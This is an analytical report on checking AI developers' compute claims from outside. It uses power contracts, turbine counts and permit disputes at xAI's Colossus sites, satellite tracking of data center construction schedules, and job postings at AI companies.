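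The terms for leaving a power contract early matter more than its price when checking claims about compute. A twenty-year contract for a gigawatt is strong evidence of a company's intentions if the company has to pay whether or not it uses the power. It is weaker evidence if the company can leave after two years for a small fee, because the contract is then closer to an option to buy power than a commitment.

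Such terms can still become public, as a case in Louisiana shows. The utility Entergy is building roughly $20 billion of power infrastructure for a Meta data center near Monroe, and had given assurances that Meta would cover the cost. At a public service commission hearing on October 7, 2026, an Entergy executive acknowledged that other customers could face costs if Meta left early. They could face costs even if Meta stayed for its full 20-year agreement, because some of the power plants would still not be paid off. Harress reports this, citing a local television station. The public therefore learned from the hearing how long the agreement runs and that Meta could leave early, but not what leaving would cost Meta.

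### Counting xAI's turbines

xAI's generators around Memphis are an unusually well-documented case, largely because local opponents kept photographing them from the air. The company wanted power sooner than the grid could deliver it, so it turned to on-site generation, meaning power made at or beside the data center. Of the 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus in April 2025, only 15 were running, according to the city's mayor. The Southern Environmental Law Center then published thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat. A working turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot, and an idle turbine cools down, so the mayor's figure could hardly have been right on the day of the flight.

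The nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reported in its investigation *'A different set of rules'* that the county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Aerial photographs from around that time showed 24 still at the site. The photographs are weaker evidence against xAI than the thermal images, because the other nine turbines may have been switched off and awaiting removal.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The best record of what happened there is the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil rights organization's federal lawsuit over the turbines' pollution. It cites emails from xAI's consultants to the state regulator and compares them with photographs. The first three turbines were on site on August 1, 2025. By September 10, the consultants were planning for 18, with a combined output of 400.5 megawatts. An aerial photograph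 from October 31 shows all 18, and a thermal image from the same day shows that at least nine were hot.

On December 11 the consultants announced nine more turbines, which would not run until they had pollution controls. Photographs from January 3, 2026 show 27 turbines in place. Their combined capacity is at least 495 megawatts, according to the complaint.

Outsiders can count turbines more easily than they can tell how much power each one produces. The capacities that the complaint lists for each model put the first 18 turbines at about 360 megawatts in total, a tenth less than the consultants' figure. Sources can disagree by much more. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), the SemiAnalysis article that counted the chillers, described seven 35-megawatt turbines as operating in Southaven in mid-September, a total of 245 megawatts. The consultants' list from that month includes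 seven turbines of one model, but the complaint rates these at 13 megawatts each, or 91 in total. If these were the same seven, SemiAnalysis overestimated their output by a factor of 2.7.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that xAI had 59 turbines without federal air permits, at least 57 of them in Southaven. Its source was another set of the consultants' emails, obtained through a public records request. The Next Web's account of the story, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, notes that the company had acknowledged only 27. xAI gave that figure in January, and it matches photographs from that month. A satellite image in the NAACP complaint still shows 27 on April 7. The January figure was therefore probably correct, and the company seems to have more than doubled the number of turbines afterward without telling the public.

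Mississippi's regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. (SpaceX renamed its AI business SpaceXAI after acquiring xAI.)

Readers of one supplier's accounts had some warning of this growth. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines, had orders for about 1,700 megawatts in 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues attributed 67% of these, about 1,140 megawatts, to xAI. Solaris expected to have over 1,100 megawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. A rental order of that size is a much firmer sign of growth than a grid request, because the supplier has to buy the machines and the customer has to pay for them. SpaceX later disclosed a turbine investment of almost $3 billion in its stock market filing, as Gizmodo reported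 in *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*.

### The dispute over permits

A power plant's permit application normally lists its generators before construction begins, so counting them doesn't require an aircraft. There was no such application for xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile and temporary. Each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI made the same argument in court.

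In its complaint, the NAACP replies that under federal rules even a turbine mounted on a vehicle is stationary unless it moves under its own power while working. It also cites the concrete pads under the turbines and exhaust stacks as tall as a three-story building. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its policy that such machines need permits. About two weeks later, Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the site and found 15 turbines running.

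The federal government later took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, and in July the EPA's administrator joined the request (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The court refused on October 19. On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines do not qualify for the mobile-source exemption and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue and leaves any penalties for later.

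Those penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the fines for a full year would total about $1.2 billion. Gaffney quotes an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 megawatts would bring in about $5 billion to $6 billion a year. A company in a hurry might well accept the fines, so a large power plant may not have a permit that outsiders can read.

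On July 31, 2026 the company announced an agreement with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It said the removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas...*). The state had already approved 41 permanent turbines in March. In the fall xAI was also installing eight generators made from old jet engines, which *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as a way around years of grid delays. Observers can compare the removals with the replacements. If the replacements come late, the site will have to run fewer chips or keep the temporary turbines past the deadline.

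### How many chips could the turbines run?

Outsiders can use the turbine records to test what Musk's company has claimed about its chips. SpaceX's stock market filing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of compute power. Epoch AI dates the start of this cluster to October 2025, based partly on Musk's posts and partly on an October 19 image in which the turbines looked fully connected.

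At 2.088 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 110,000 chips need about 230 megawatts. A peak overhead of 1.4 for cooling and losses brings the whole facility to about 320 megawatts. The 18 turbines on site at the end of October could produce 400.5 megawatts by the consultants' figure and about 360 by the complaint's. Either is enough. (The better-known figure of 495 megawatts would be the wrong one to use here, because the last nine turbines did not arrive until December.)

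If SpaceX instead meant Nvidia's two-chip unit of the same name, the cluster would have 220,000 chips and need about 640 megawatts. The turbines could not supply that much, so the grid would have had to provide at least 240 megawatts. The building was an existing warehouse and presumably had an ordinary grid connection. But Ontiveros and colleagues saw no substation on the site in an image from August 2025, and 240 megawatts is 1.6 times the capacity of the 150-megawatt substation at the first Colossus.

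SpaceX's own numbers also fit only if each processor is a single chip. Its 210 megawatts divided among 110,000 processors is 1.9 kilowatts each, but two 1.2-kilowatt chips would need 2.4 kilowatts, before counting the rest of the server.

The thermal image from October 31 gives the company's claim less support. The nine turbines that were clearly hot could generate between 153 and 165 megawatts by the complaint's ratings, about half of the cluster's peak demand of 320 megawatts. Data centers usually draw less than their peak, but even at 60% of it the cluster would need 192 megawatts. More turbines may have been running than the camera picked up, the grid may have supplied the difference, or many of the chips may have been idle that day. On November 5 the consultants told the regulator that the turbines of both main models were operating. The company had enough generating capacity for the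 chips it claimed, but there is no direct evidence that all of them were running in October.

The table repeats the calculation for later dates. Dividing the turbines' capacity by 1.4 gives the most IT power they could support, and dividing that by 2.088 kilowatts per chip gives the most GB200 chips they could run. The calculation assumes no grid power and no spare turbines.

| Date | Turbines on site | Capacity (MW) | Maximum IT power (MW) | Maximum number of chips |
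|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 400.5 | 286 | 137,000 |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | 495 | 354 | 169,000 |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 | 1,268 | 607,000 |

The January row can be used to check Musk's January 17 announcement that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt cluster and already operational. Even if the gigawatt included cooling, the turbines could have supplied less than half of it, and nine of them were not supposed to run until they had pollution controls. The grid would have had to provide more than 500 megawatts, since batteries at the site only store power and could not have made up the difference for long. Epoch had rejected the same announcement because there were too few coolers. The turbine count supports the same conclusion using different equipment, so it is much less likely that Epoch had misjudged the cooling fans.

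By July the limit was far less useful. The turbines could have supported up to 1,268 megawatts of IT power, well above the 946 that Epoch AI estimates for mid-June. Epoch had calculated only about 900 from the generating equipment. Some turbines may have arrived after Epoch's image, or Epoch may have allowed for spares, which a data center needs if it has no grid connection. Gas turbines also lose output in hot weather, when the coolers need the most power. With this much room for error, nobody could have used the turbines to tell a claim of 900 megawatts from one of 1,200. The chip count in the last row is also slightly too high, because many of the newer chips at the site are GB300s, which use a little more power.

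### What the power is for

Even an exact figure for a site's power use would not show what the chips are doing. On a monthly bill, electricity for training a new model looks the same as electricity for answering customers' questions. Large training runs can make thousands of chips speed up and pause together, so rapid swings in demand might help tell the two apart. But detecting those swings would require readings taken seconds or minutes apart, which utilities and data center operators do not normally publish.

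A contract also names the customer that pays for the electricity, which may be a landlord, a cloud company or a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. For example, MZX Tech owns the Southaven plant, and an outsider would need to know that MZX Tech belongs to xAI.

A claim of this kind arose in the Mississippi lawsuit. The Justice Department argued that curbing the turbines could threaten national security because Grok supports American military operations, The Next Web reports. According to Gaffney, the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in a declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. But Grok shares Colossus 2 with other users, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as one of them from June, the month the Justice Department intervened. The number of turbines therefore doesn't show how much of their electricity was going to Grok.

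## Is a data center being built on schedule?

A developer's claims about its future compute depend on when its data centers open. In 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that the company had "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic because it had moved earlier to secure compute. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* quotes the memo and argues that the advantage exists only if the data centers are finished on time. Many of those data centers belong to Stargate, a $500 billion program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the program had seven American sites in mid-April, and only the one in Abilene was running.

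### From cleared land to running chips

Large data centers are built in much the same order. Workers clear the land, pour foundations, raise a steel frame and put on a roof. Cooling units, backup generators and a substation appear outside, while electricians and pipe fitters work indoors, out of a satellite's view. An analyst can estimate when a site will be finished by identifying its stage in a dated image and adding the time the remaining stages took at other sites. Images can also reveal that work has stopped, as Epoch AI found in January 2025 at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

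Analysts often use Abilene for comparison. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* reports that its builder, Crusoe, finished the first shell (the frame, walls and roof) six months after land clearing began and had the first phase running after 15 months. Cleanview has measured no faster builder, so a forecast based on Abilene is optimistic. Whole campuses take longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to one gigawatt, with a warning that this figure is still unproven. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say a data center can take more than four years from the purchase of the land.

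Companies and analysts also mean different things by a "finished" building. A builder's promised date is often when it hands the building to the tenant, who still has to install and test the servers. In June 2026 the first building of a CoreWeave site in Texas had its roof, coolers and generators, but Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* still lists it at zero megawatts because construction was under way around it and the chips probably weren't all installed.

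The wait between handover and operation is hard to judge from overhead images. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI counted four of Abilene's eight buildings as running. Five days later, Oracle's own figure implied that only two were. The permits for Buildings 3 and 4 gave March as the end date for construction. Cleanview treats the two buildings as behind schedule because they were still not online in June, but that date was for construction, and the builders seem to have met it.

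### The dispute of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported an estimate by SynMax, a company that sells analysis of satellite images, that almost 40% of American data center projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. SynMax also estimated that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to a summary of the story by Delfineo (2026). The second figure is hard to interpret without the due dates. A site due in December 2027 still had 20 months, five more than Abilene's first phase took, but a site due in January 2027 had only nine.

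Two of the projects were for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building a ten-building campus for Oracle, with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in early April SynMax saw six cleared plots there, with signs of building on only one. SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 at the typical pace, according to Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment*. In Milam County, where SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building the other project, SynMax saw one building under construction.

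The companies denied any delays. OpenAI called its building program "on schedule", and Oracle told the newspaper that each data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy said Milam was also on schedule and would be among the fastest-built data centers of its kind.

Checking a denial of this kind requires knowing the original promise. W.Media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) reported at the time that Vantage had promised only the first Shackelford building by the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware mistakenly gives that as the delivery date for the entire project, which would have made the companies' position absurd.

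SynMax's assessment of the site was also more pessimistic than other analysts'. In an image from April 13, Cleanview counted five buildings going up and foundations for two more. A day later, Epoch AI saw steel frames on three buildings, one of which was getting its roof. The number of buildings could not have changed that much in a day, so the analysts must have had different standards for what counts as a building under way. SynMax's image was somewhat older, but a few days' work is unlikely to explain all of the difference between its assessment and the others'.

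### Shackelford and Milam since April

The Shackelford site made good progress over the summer. By September 4, five buildings had complete roofs, and workers seemed to be installing coolers and generators at three of them, according to the satellite viewer in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. No chips were running. The table compares Shackelford's first building with the first buildings at Abilene, using dates from Epoch AI and Cleanview.

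| Stage | Abilene | Shackelford |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | late May 2024 | August 1, 2025 |
| Steel frame begins | September 2024 | mid-January 2026 |
| Roof | complete by about late November 2024 | under way in mid-April 2026 |
| Cooling units | in place by late June 2025 | being installed in early September 2026 |
| Chips running | late September 2025 | not yet in early September 2026 |

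Shackelford started more slowly but had nearly caught up by the cooling stage, which both sites reached about 13 months after land clearing. Abilene's first building opened about three months later. If Shackelford's first building takes as long, it would open in December 2026, just within the promised period. The images alone don't show that the companies were wrong.

The paperwork casts more doubt on the schedule. By July, a filing with the Texas licensing department listed February 15, 2027 as the completion date for construction of the first building at Stargate Shackelford. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) adds six months for installation and testing, for an estimated start of operations in mid-August 2027. Six months may be too long, since Epoch put the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene only about two months after their permitted completion date.

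Power does not seem to be holding up the first building. The campus will run entirely on its own gas engines, and the state approved all 620 engines, totaling 2,582 megawatts, only on November 19. But the builder already had a permit for 709 megawatts, as Thomas reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's...* (2026). If the full capacity is split evenly, each building gets about 258 megawatts, so the earlier permit would have covered two buildings and most of a third. Thomas still described the campus as under construction on November 20.

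SynMax was therefore closer on the date at Shackelford. It had called December possible and 2027 more realistic, and the state filing now points to 2027. If Vantage promised to hand over the building by the end of December, it will be about six and a half weeks late, which is within SynMax's three-month threshold. If it promised a running data center by then, Epoch's date makes it seven and a half months late. SynMax's estimate for the typical pace, the end of 2027, now looks too pessimistic.

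The evidence is weaker at Milam. The plan called for one building at that stage, and SynMax found one. *FREEBIRD DATA CENTER PHASE 1* (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, 2026) lists a single building with four data halls, begun in October 2025 and due for completion on October 15, 2026. The registration is dated April 15, two days before the newspaper story. An image from March showed the building's frame and part of its roof.

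SB Energy later had to describe its progress in a filing for a stock market listing. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the version from the end of August, which said that "No data center capacity is currently in operation" and that SB Energy could not assure investors that its projects would be completed on time "or at all". The second statement is weak evidence because lawyers put something like it in almost every such filing. The first is a plain fact about the company, and it was still true on November 19, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of a later version. The company then had 0.8 gigawatts under construction, about the sum of Milam's 753 megawatts and a small site in Austin.

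Five weeks after the registered completion date, SB Energy still counted all of Milam as under construction. The first building may have been finished and waiting for servers, so this is only moderate evidence of a delay. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026) reported that in August the company expected its first data center revenue to come from the Austin site. The article also gives a reason to be wary of the company's press statements. SB Energy's spokesperson had repeatedly suggested that the Austin site would not be a data center, but the filing describes it as one dozens of times.

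Nobody can yet check SynMax's national figure of 40%, because a site due in December 2026 won't be three months late until the end of March 2027. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (June 2026) defines a delay as construction progress that lags behind a date given to investors or tracked by SynMax's partner IIR Energy. By that measure, several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, and the delays were concentrated in late 2027. SynMax sells its data to investors, who will pay more for it if delays are common and hard to spot.

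### Will half of 2026 capacity be late or cancelled?

In early April, Bloomberg reported figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm, which expected about 12 gigawatts of American data centers to open in 2026 but found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Within days, other outlets were claiming that half of the country's planned data centers were being delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who trace this history, replied in June that the count relied on announcements that were never credible.

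Their main objection is to the total that the missing capacity is divided by. On Sightline's figures, construction had not begun on 7 of the 12 gigawatts, or 58%. But SemiAnalysis says that Sightline's figure for capacity under construction is too low "by multiples", and that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. The table shows how much the percentage would depend on what the total includes if the true figure were, for example, 10 gigawatts.

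| What the total includes | Total (GW) | Not begun (GW) | Share not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline's figures | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| The same, plus 5 GW of construction that Sightline missed | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Only projects under construction | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Some announcements don't belong in the total. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus named Data City, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of work in satellite images and little on the company's website beyond a contact button. CloudBurst, in San Marcos, Texas, has a planned size of 1.2 gigawatts, but its builder promised only 50 megawatts for 2026. Some public estimates nevertheless put the whole 1.2 gigawatts in that year, so the other 1,150 megawatts would look delayed when they didn't appear.

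But leaving out everything that hasn't begun makes the share zero by definition. Deciding beforehand which projects are serious is fairer. SemiAnalysis generally regards a project as past the riskiest stage when it has at least two, and preferably three, of land, a definite source of power, and permits. An observer could apply this test in January and count in December how many of the qualifying projects had opened. Projects under construction can also be late, as Shackelford shows, so even a correct count of them would not show how much capacity will open on time.

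SemiAnalysis sells a rival dataset, so it has an interest in the argument. As evidence of quality, it reports that its forecast for the largest cloud companies' own buildings at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% in six months. This shows that the forecast was stable, but checking its accuracy would require comparing it with what actually opened. The comparison with the two cloud companies also isn't quite fair to Sightline, because SemiAnalysis does not separate buildings due in 2026 from those due later, while Sightline's 5 gigawatts were part of what Sightline expected in 2026.

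The two firms hardly disagree that most of the 7 gigawatts would not come online in 2026. The fastest builder took 15 months, so a large site where work hadn't begun by April was very unlikely to open by December. But the figures don't support the claim that these projects were cancelled, since a project that hasn't started may still open in 2028.

### Counting chillers in New Jersey

Cooling units are the most useful thing to look for late in construction. DataOne is building a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne's chief executive set public targets of 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year, which Nebius later repeated. DataOne had never built a data center in the United States, and it hoped to save time with prefabricated parts.

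Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these targets with satellite images. The shell went up very fast, but installing the equipment took far longer. In June DataOne acknowledged a delay of about a month. In September an executive said the first 50-megawatt building was about to be delivered, but images from that month show chillers for only 25 megawatts being installed on the roof. On December 15 workers were still installing the second batch. About 25 megawatts were therefore running at the end of the year, a quarter of what DataOne had promised.

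The missing chillers are strong evidence that the data center was behind schedule, since cooling limits how many chips can run. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four. DataOne's promise was unrealistic, since even 10 or 11 months is fast by the industry's standards.

Core Scientific was preparing data centers for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas, and had promised to deliver 250 megawatts across its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025. An image from October 29 shows several buildings at Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis says it warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its quarterly results. SemiAnalysis chose both examples after the fact, and it doesn't say how often it predicted delays that didn't happen.

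### Oracle's New Mexico campus

For a site at an earlier stage, documents can matter more than images. Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, is meant to serve OpenAI and generate its own electricity from gas. On June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, public records already showed that this date would be very hard to meet.

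The first problem was the air permits. In November 2025 the state regulator received applications for two separate gas power plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Above that level, a plant counts as a major source of pollution and its review takes much longer. The applicant proposed limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons, or nearly 500 together. In December the regulator replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that the proposed limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, it ordered a hearing and moved its target for a decision from April to July.

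Oracle solved this problem on April 27 by withdrawing the applications for turbines and applying to use fuel cells instead. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and these would emit about 37 tons a year. But they still need gas, and the site had no pipeline.

Transwestern had agreed to have a pipeline in service by August 15, 2026. In January it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines, for a fast-track certificate. In March the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not given its approval. Transwestern did not resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, and FERC opened a full review on May 15. Oracle gave investors its date less than four weeks later. SemiAnalysis now expects the site to get its first power in 2029.

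This chronology comes from SemiAnalysis's reading of the records, and SemiAnalysis gives the file numbers (10732 and 10734 at the state regulator, CP26-80-000 at FERC) so anyone can check it. Cleanview separately reports that the land office blocked the pipeline in March and that environmental groups were asking FERC for a slower process.

The images alone would have made a weaker case. In April, seven months after construction began in New Mexico, Cleanview found no buildings going up. Abilene had a finished shell by the same stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* shows structural work on the main buildings by June 22, but no completed roofs. At Abilene, Crusoe went from the start of vertical construction to running chips in 12 months. At that pace, a first building in New Mexico could have been ready by mid-2027, though perhaps without power.

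Oracle's date hasn't arrived, so it could still be right. Oracle might find another source of power, or it might mean only that it will hand over a building before there is gas to run it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), updated in September, still lists the campus as under construction and projects its full compute for the last quarter of 2028. That is earlier than SemiAnalysis expects any power, but it still makes working compute in early 2027 unlikely.

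### How early a delay becomes visible

The warning time in these cases ranges from about two months to a year and a half. The missing chillers were visible two months before the deadline at Denton and a little over three months before it at the New Jersey site. SynMax questioned the Shackelford date more than eight months before the end of 2026. In New Mexico, the regulator sent its letters about 18 months before the end of the period that Oracle later gave, and the land office issued its refusal about 15 months before the end of that period.

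Earlier evidence is less certain. Oracle got around its air permit problem within months by switching to fuel cells, so the December letters alone were not enough to predict a long delay. DataOne had no comparable workaround when its roof still lacked chillers two weeks before the deadline.

Uncleared land can signal a delay about as early as a permit can. SynMax found that half of the projects first promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 16 to 18 months ahead. In June 2026, many projects due in late 2027 had not cleared land. But half of the earlier group hadn't either at a similar point, so uncleared land a year and a half before the deadline is a reason to doubt the schedule, but not strong evidence of a delay.

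### Why a late building need not mean a late model

A developer whose building is late can often get compute elsewhere. SynMax reports that Google has agreed to rent 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month until June 2029, and sees this as a way to avoid waiting for new buildings. Developers also move their plans between sites. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene and moved the planned capacity to other sites, and Microsoft took over the project.

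A delayed building may also account for only a modest share of a developer's planned compute. Epoch AI projects 308,000 H100-equivalents for Shackelford's first building, about 30% of what it estimates for Abilene. OpenAI also rents compute elsewhere, so if that building were several months late, it would still have most of the compute it had planned. A delay to all ten buildings, or to several Stargate sites at once, would be much harder to make up.

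Even if a data center opens on time, its compute may not always be available. Cleanview, citing The Information, notes that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of power and cooling problems. To predict a model's release from a construction schedule, an outsider would also need to know which site the developer planned to train the model at and what other compute the developer could use instead.

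## What do job advertisements reveal about a developer's plans?

Job advertisements can help reveal a developer's plans, because a company that wants to make a device with a camera, for example, has to find people who know about cameras. Satellite images and building permits show how much compute a developer may soon have, but seldom how it plans to use that compute. An advertised role may lead to one hire, several or none.

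### Copying and sorting a careers page

An analyst first copies every listing on a company's careers page on a single day, since companies take listings down when they fill a job or change their minds. The analyst then removes duplicates, which takes some judgment. Anthropic's *Join our team*, in a copy from April 23, 2026, has six lines for account executives who speak French, Portuguese or Spanish, one in London and one in Dublin for each language. Anthropic may have wanted six people, or three who could work in either city. The title "Forward Deployed Engineer, Applied AI", for engineers who help customers use AI, appears on four lines, one of which covers five separate groups of American cities, so it could count as one role, four or eight.

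Listing numbers can sometimes show whether two job advertisements are for the same opening. A listing such as Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Claude Design* has its own page on a recruitment website, with a number in the address. Two openings with the same title have different numbers, and an old opening may keep its number under a new title.

The analyst then sorts the roles by function, but titles alone can mislead. The Claude Design job belongs with software engineering, not design, because Claude Design is a product. A "TPU Kernel Engineer" writes software for chips that Google designed. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for a "Silicon Engineer" and a "Research Engineer, Chip Design RL". According to Digital Citizen's *Anthropic Offers Up to $850,000 for Engineers Teaching AI to Design Chips*, the Silicon Engineer would develop Anthropic's own chip, and the Research Engineer would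 train AI systems to design chips. A title search for "chip" would have found only the Research Engineer job.

Comparing a jobs page with an archived copy shows how hiring has changed, but a renamed role can look like a new one. A copy of Anthropic's *Join our team* from April 4 lists an "Anthropic AI Safety Fellow" and an "Anthropic AI Security Fellow". By April 23 the titles were "Anthropic Fellows Program — AI Safety" and "Anthropic Fellows Program — AI Security". Software that matched titles would report two closed roles and two new ones, although Anthropic had probably just renamed them.

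Even a perfect count gives extra weight to jobs that are hard to fill:

open roles = new roles per month × months each role stays open

The number of vacancies on a company's page depends on how long jobs take to fill as well as how many the company advertises. If a company advertises ten sales jobs and ten research jobs every month, and fills the sales jobs in two months but the research jobs in six, its page will typically show 20 sales jobs and 60 research jobs, although it is hiring equally for both. Anyone who uses engineering vacancies to test a claim about automation also has to allow for how long those jobs take to fill.

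### Epoch AI's study of American developers

Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses data from early March and covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The biggest change over the previous year was in sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | A year earlier | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sales and related work | 17% | 31% |
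| Anthropic: technical jobs helping customers adopt AI (part of the above) | 5% | 11% |
| OpenAI: sales and related work | 18% | 28% |
| OpenAI: technical jobs helping customers adopt AI (part of the above) | 11% | 17% |

Technical jobs account for six of the 14 percentage points of growth in Anthropic's sales share, and six of the ten points of growth in OpenAI's. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of AI products. That is plausible, but a company would also advertise for these engineers if it were simply gaining customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026).

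Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These figures don't show whether the companies were losing interest in research, because the study gives no research share for the year before. Research hiring can also hold steady while its share of listings falls. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in all, including roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales. If OpenAI had advertised 350 jobs a year earlier, 14% of them in research, the number of research openings would have been the same.

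Denain and Hutcheson also looked for signs of new products. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device and seven in robotics. Google DeepMind had nine robotics roles, from which they inferred that it was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Anthropic had no chip roles, but it was looking for people to oversee the outside firms that design and build its data centers, and three lawyers to negotiate data center contracts.

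### Did later events bear out the inferences?

One of OpenAI's device roles involved building camera systems for a battery-powered portable product, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. From these, Denain and Hutcheson inferred a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first device would be a screenless smart speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*). The camera and battery match the postings described in the study, but nothing in those postings suggested a speaker or moving parts.

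BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed* notes that OpenAI had still not announced the device at that point, so the comparison is with anonymous sources, not a finished product. The camera was no longer news by March, because MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had relayed a report of it on February 20, before Epoch collected its data. The postings still added something because OpenAI wrote them itself, while the February report came from elsewhere.

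The inference about OpenAI's chips held up best. On June 24, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI said the chip went from design to production in nine months, so work on it must have begun by about September 2025. The chip program is older. Clive Chan, who says he was its second hardware employee, joined OpenAI in January 2024, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI’s Custom Chips lead Clive Chan leaves, joins Anthropic*. The 21 openings therefore showed that OpenAI was still hiring for a program that was already two years old.

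Anthropic's lack of advertised chip roles was a poor predictor of what it did later in the year. Denain and Hutcheson wrote that the company had no chip effort of its own, which was probably right in March. On April 10, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering designing chips but had no dedicated team, and its careers page listed no chip design jobs on April 23. In June, Chan moved to Anthropic (The Decoder, *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*). In July, there were reports that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing.

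Anthropic confirmed on August 5 that it was building a chip team, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* quotes a listing from that time for "someone who has shipped silicon". Anyone watching only the careers page would have learned of the plan about four months after Reuters' readers did.

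### What 1,604 Chinese postings show

Job advertisements matter more in China, where outsiders have fewer documents to examine. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One of its main questions is whether these companies still depend on Nvidia.

ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up the system that runs its language models, using Nvidia's CUDA software. The posting also named TensorRT-LLM, a library for running models on Nvidia chips. ByteDance would have little use for such an engineer unless it ran models on those chips. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or chips from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. This is good evidence that ByteDance was at least exploring Chinese chips, but it is weaker evidence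 of regular use than if the posting had required that knowledge.

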